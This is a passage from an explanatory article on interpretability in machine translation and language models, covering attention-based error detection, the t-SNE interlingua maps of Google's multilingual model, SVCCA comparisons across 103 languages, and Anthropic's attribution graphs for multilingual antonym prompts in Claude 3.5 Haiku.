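Detection of hallucinations depended heavily on the layer. For fully unrelated translations, concentration had an AUROC above 0.93 in the second to fifth layers, but only 0.58 in the first and 0.75 in the last. For partly unrelated and repetitive translations, no layer exceeded 0.67, and the last layer had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.37, respectively, which is worse than guessing. Displaying only the last layer's attention could therefore make some hallucinations look less suspicious than correct translations.

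The measure also depends on where the attention falls. In a four-word sentence, attention concentrated on the first word has to move 1.5 positions in total to become even, compared with 1 if it is concentrated on the second. Part of the difference between layers could therefore reflect which positions they attend to. Also, a layer where detection works well isn't necessarily where the error began.

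### Finding the wrong words

Most translation errors affect a few words in an otherwise sound sentence. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested whether signals from within a model can locate them, using three models and 12 translation directions. The table gives average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the words and equals the share of wrong words for a random one:

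| Signal | mBART-50, encyclopedia texts | Aya23, mixed texts | NLLB, social media and biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Spread of attention weights | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Spread of next-word probabilities | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Best separately trained error detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Attention was hardly better than chance. The next-word probabilities were more useful and don't require examining the hidden layers. All the scores look low partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. On the third collection, a typical human editor scored only 0.28 when measured against other editors' changes.

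The third collection comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment in which many of the same researchers tested whether highlighting suspicious words helps professional translators. This is closer to the user test missing from the 2017 and 2018 papers. Twenty-four professionals corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlighting, while others saw words highlighted based on a trained error detector, the translation model's uncertainty, or other professionals' corrections. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the model ten times with random units switched off and recorded how much each word's probability varied.

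No kind of highlighting made the translators consistently faster. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlighting corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without it, and the highlighting based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 in both languages. But the model hadn't generated the planted words, so they probably stood out more than its own mistakes would. There were also only three translators per condition in each language, so individual differences could have affected the results a lot.

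Most of the translators said the highlighting hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found it distracting. Even highlighting based on other professionals' corrections got little praise, so more accurate highlighting may not be enough to make it useful. The experiment didn't test explanations, since highlighting shows which word is suspicious but not which stage of the model produced it.

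### Errors in large language models

Researchers have also tried editing language models' internal features to change how they translate. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma-2 that are active when the model is asked to translate. Amplifying one of them reduced the hallucination rate for English to Chinese from 19.2% to 10.4%. It also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had used only Chinese translations to find it. Switching off a group of such features in one layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points.

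These edits are good evidence that the features affect whether Gemma-2 carries out the task. They are weaker evidence about individual wrong words, because Wu and colleagues counted refusals, empty answers and text in the wrong language as hallucinations.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found that in three families of language models, one small set of attention heads affects which language the model writes, and another affects whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source. Switching off either set mainly disrupted that set's function. This selectivity makes the result more convincing, since damage to any important part of a model could make its translations worse in general. However, a head's average attention weight is not a reliable guide to its importance. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine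 Translation* (2026) found that the average attention score did not always correspond to the model's performance.

Hidden states may add little to error detection beyond what the output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined several signals from the output. Adding hidden states to these raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The paper didn't test translation, where the results might differ.

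In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact point where a hallucination starts in a language model's text, using the hidden states of a second model that processed the text. This worked as well as using the first model's own states, and sometimes better, even when the second model was smaller. Much of the signal that marks a hallucination must therefore be available from the text itself, so finding it in a model's hidden states doesn't show that those states caused the error.

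## From a map of sentences to a graph of features

Lists of similar hidden states can suggest what one state contains. Google researchers used the same kind of comparison to study a whole multilingual translation model and find out whether it represents a sentence's meaning the same way in each language.

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a single model on many language pairs at once. They put a marker for the target language at the start of each source sentence and changed nothing else in the design. All the pairs share one encoder, one decoder, one attention mechanism and one vocabulary of word pieces. The model gets no label for the source language.

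Such a model can translate between two languages without having been trained on that pair. A model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.6 BLEU from Portuguese to Spanish. Training on both directions of both pairs raised the score to 24.8. Translating through English with two separate models still scored much higher, at 30.9. From Spanish to Japanese, direct translation scored 9.1 and translation through English scored 18.0.

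Johnson and colleagues believed the shared design led the model to learn a form of interlingua, a representation of meaning that isn't tied to any particular language. The low scores suggested that any interlingua was incomplete, so the researchers looked at the model's internal vectors.

### A map of 444 translations

They made their main picture as follows:

1. They collected 74 sentences that each existed in English, Japanese and Korean.
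2. A model trained between English and the other two languages translated each version into the two remaining languages, which gave 74 × 6 = 444 translations.
3. At every decoding step they recorded the context vector that attention passes to the decoder. This gave 9,978 vectors.
4. They used t-SNE to place the vectors in three dimensions, and drew lines between consecutive steps of the same translation.
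5. They gave all the points that came from the same sentence, in any language, the same random colour.

The points formed clear clusters, each with a single colour. One cluster came from a sentence about the height of the stratosphere. When the team recoloured that cluster by source language, it showed all three languages. They called such pictures "strong visual evidence" of a shared representation.

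Some of this clustering would occur without an interlingua. The English-to-Japanese and English-to-Korean translations of a sentence have the same English source, apart from the marker, so their encoder states should be similar. Only the mixing of source languages within a cluster is informative. The stratosphere sentence is also a weak example, because it contains "10km" and "50km". Johnson and colleagues note elsewhere that Japanese and Korean text shares many word pieces, such as numbers and names, with other languages. Sentences without shared pieces would be a better test.

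Sentences can cluster by meaning even when their vectors depend on the language. Suppose translations of a sentence lie 5 units apart and different sentences lie 50 units apart. The map will probably show one cluster per sentence, although a simple classifier could tell the languages apart.

### Translations in a separate region

Johnson and colleagues also published a counterexample. They mapped 459 translations of 153 sentences, made by the model trained to translate Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. Many of the translations from Portuguese to Spanish, a pair the model wasn't trained on, lay in a large region of their own, while others lay near the translations for the trained pairs.

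The separated translations tended to have lower BLEU scores. To measure the relationship, the team compared each Portuguese-to-Spanish translation with a translation of the same sentence for a trained pair. Two translations can have different numbers of steps, so they treated each one as a path γ through the 1,024-dimensional space, running from 0 at its first vector to 1 at its last. They then averaged the distance d between the two paths at m evenly spaced points, where m is the number of word pieces in the longer one:

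```
dissimilarity = (1/m) Σ_(i=0 to m−1) d( γ_1(i/(m−1)), γ_2(i/(m−1)) )
```

For example, if a translation has three vectors, they are at 0, 0.5 and 1. To compare it with a translation that has five, the formula also needs its values at 0.25 and 0.75, the midpoints between neighbouring vectors.

The dissimilarity had a correlation of −0.42 with the BLEU score, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation in quality. This is better evidence than the gap on the map because it uses the original vectors. But unusual sentences could cause both odd vectors and bad translations. The dissimilarity also increases when word order differs, because two translations that draw on the same source words in a different order pass through similar vectors at different times. Johnson and colleagues said that a definitive answer needed further investigation.

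### How t-SNE places points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. With x for the original vectors and y for their positions on the map, its main quantities are

```
p_(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)
q_ij    = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹
cost    = Σ_(i≠j) p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)
```

The first line turns distances from point i into shares that add up to 1, with close neighbours getting most of the total. Averaging the shares in both directions and dividing by the number of points gives p_ij. The second line similarly turns distances in the map into shares. The algorithm usually starts from random positions and moves the points to reduce the cost function, which creates a pull between neighbours and a push between all points.

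The algorithm sets the width σ_i separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the method on artificial data with a known structure. Wattenberg and Viégas had also worked on the translation map. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew them about the same size. The adjustable widths remove the difference in spread, because a neighbour at distance 1 with a width of 0.5 gives exp(−2), and so does a neighbour at distance 10 with a width of 5.

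Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. In another test, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the tested values worked. At a distance of five widths, the exponential is about 0.000004, and at 25 widths it is far smaller. Both are practically zero, so the cost function barely favors drawing the second gap wider than the first.

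The method can even produce clusters from noise. With a perplexity of 2, it split a cloud of 500 random points in 100 dimensions into meaningless clumps. Some data also gives different maps on different runs, so Wattenberg and colleagues recommend making several maps with different perplexities.

These distortions affect the two translation maps differently. In the map of English, Japanese and Korean, t-SNE did not use the colours, so clumps produced by noise would have had mixed colours. Single-colour clusters are therefore good evidence that a vector's nearest neighbours usually come from the same sentence. In the Portuguese map, the size of the separate region is a poor measure of how much its vectors vary, nor is the width of the gap a good measure of how different they are from the rest.

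### Measuring similarity across 103 languages

A direct measurement avoids these problems. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) studied a transformer that Google had trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs for translation between English and 102 other languages. The paper's test set contained the same almost 3,000 sentences in every language.

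For each language and layer, they averaged the hidden states over the positions in each sentence, which gave one vector per sentence. They then compared two languages in three steps, a method called SVCCA:

1. For each language, keep the directions that account for 99% of the variation between sentences.
2. Find the combinations of these directions that correlate most strongly between the two languages.
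3. Average the correlations to get a single score.

The SVCCA score measures whether the sentence vectors for two languages form the same pattern, even if the patterns lie in different places. Suppose one number in the vectors is 1, 3 and 2 for three Portuguese sentences, and 101, 103 and 102 for the same sentences in Spanish. The correlation is perfect, but the t-SNE map would show the two languages in separate places.

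Kudugunta and colleagues found that the languages grouped mainly by language family, and by branch within each family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian in Roman. Script mattered most in the word vectors and less towards the top of the encoder.

For translation into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer, but were still "far from perfectly aligned" at the top of the encoder. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports similarity scores of around 0.5 to 0.6, rising through the encoder. For translation out of English, the encoder's representations of the same English sentence moved apart depending on the target language. This would not happen in an encoder that produced a true interlingua, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't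 depend on the target language.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because SVCCA searches for the best-matching directions and will find some correlation even in unrelated data. With 3,000 sentences and, say, 500 directions per language, random vectors would give a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.4. Comparing scores between layers or language pairs is safer. Averaging over a sentence also discards word order.

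After this study, any question about whether the model had a shared representation needed to specify the languages, the layer and the direction. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) criticizes both this work and the 2016 map for not quantifying the effect for each language and for paying little attention to how representations help transfer between languages. To find out whether the decoder uses what similar vectors have in common, researchers have to change the shared part and see whether the output changes.

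### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Unlike the encoder-decoder translators above, it is a general language model, and it wasn't asked to translate. The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the model completed each prompt in the language it was written in.

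Their display is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one predicted word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one. It begins with a replacement model, which substitutes more interpretable features for the units in the feedforward layers. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder. This network is related to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what each feedforward layer computes from its input. With x for the input to layer ℓ, the calculation is

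```
a_ℓ = JumpReLU( W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ )
ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k
```

The first line computes the features' activations, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line approximates the layer's output by adding up contributions from features in that layer and all earlier layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers label them by reading passages that activate them.

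The replacement is far from exact. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest version of the replacement predicted the same next word or word part as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues left out the easiest cases, in which the original's confidence in its prediction was at least 80%.

For each prompt they therefore build a local version. They add error terms equal to the difference between the original and the replacement at every point, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalization (a step that rescales vectors) at their values from that prompt. The local version then gives exactly the original output. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

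A node in the graph is one of four things: an active feature at one position, a word or word part in the prompt, an error term, or a candidate for the next word. An edge shows the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge from node s to node t, the strength is

```
A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)
```

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with a_s. For example, an activation of 2 and a rate of 1.5 give an edge of 3. If the only other edge into t is −2, the total input to t is 1 before its threshold is applied. For GoogLeNet, the same product of activation and gradient was only an approximation. In the local replacement model, the edges into a feature add up exactly because the model's other nonlinear steps are frozen.

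Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes", which appear in the published diagrams.

In the simplified graphs for the three prompts, one group of features represents "small" and another represents antonyms. Both lead to a group that promotes words for "large". Separate features track the language of the prompt by responding to cues such as the opening quotation mark, and lead to the word in that language.

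Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in every language and still have little effect on the answer in some of them. The three diagrams therefore look more alike than they would if they showed individual features.

### Swapping features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

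| Features suppressed | Features added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | A different language | The answer in the new language |

The first two swaps are much stronger evidence of a shared representation than a cluster on a map. Features taken from an English prompt changed the French and Chinese answers in the expected way, so the model must be able to use them in all three languages.

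However, the edits had to be large to change the answer. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in the synonym prompt, and the reported experiment made them six times as active. Such large edits show what a feature can do, but its normal contribution may be smaller.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the method holds the early layers at the edited values and direct effects there have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

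The graph also leaves out the central step, in which the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend. Because the method freezes the attention weights, it can show what information a head moved but not why. The team drew this connection as a dotted line and described it as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

The team ran a broader test on paragraphs about many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. The team compared the results with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends, which resembles the convergence in the encoder and divergence in the decoder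 that Kudugunta and colleagues found. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model.

English still had a special role in the shared representation. The features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

### Replications and the work behind a graph

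Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies come from these successes, and they say that even the case studies capture only a small part of what the model does.

Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. If every graph takes three hours, successful or not, and one in four is informative, getting one informative graph takes about twelve hours.

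Anthropic released open-source tools for making the graphs in May 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode later reported on replications with small open models. Their examples include a graph of Google's Gemma-2-2B completing the French prompt about the opposite of "petit". They describe the replicated graphs as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. By the time of their report, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

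The group also found serious limitations. In many graphs, error terms are so common that nobody can trace the important paths. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. The features can also break up geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it, but the graphs for addition show separate lookup rules. A projection such as t-SNE may preserve some geometry but contains none of the model's calculations.

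A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not necessarily give a better graph. When the group trained a replacement for GPT-2 further to match the original's next-word probabilities, a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence that the graphs traced to the prompt, rather than to error terms, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

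Later projects have made the graphs easier to produce and extended them to other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that generate images. Computing each graph on a single graphics processor took an average of 46 minutes for one model and 23 minutes for another.

*DifFRACT* also tested its graphs by switching off one feature at a time in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicted. The median rank correlations for three models were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A strong edge is therefore a useful sign of a real effect, but the graphs must rank many individual edges in the wrong order.

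Computing a graph takes much less human time than interpreting it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping the nodes automatically to reduce the work of labelling supernodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. When people choose the groups, two experts could draw different diagrams from the same graph, and a reader who has only one diagram can't tell how much of it depended on the choice of groups.
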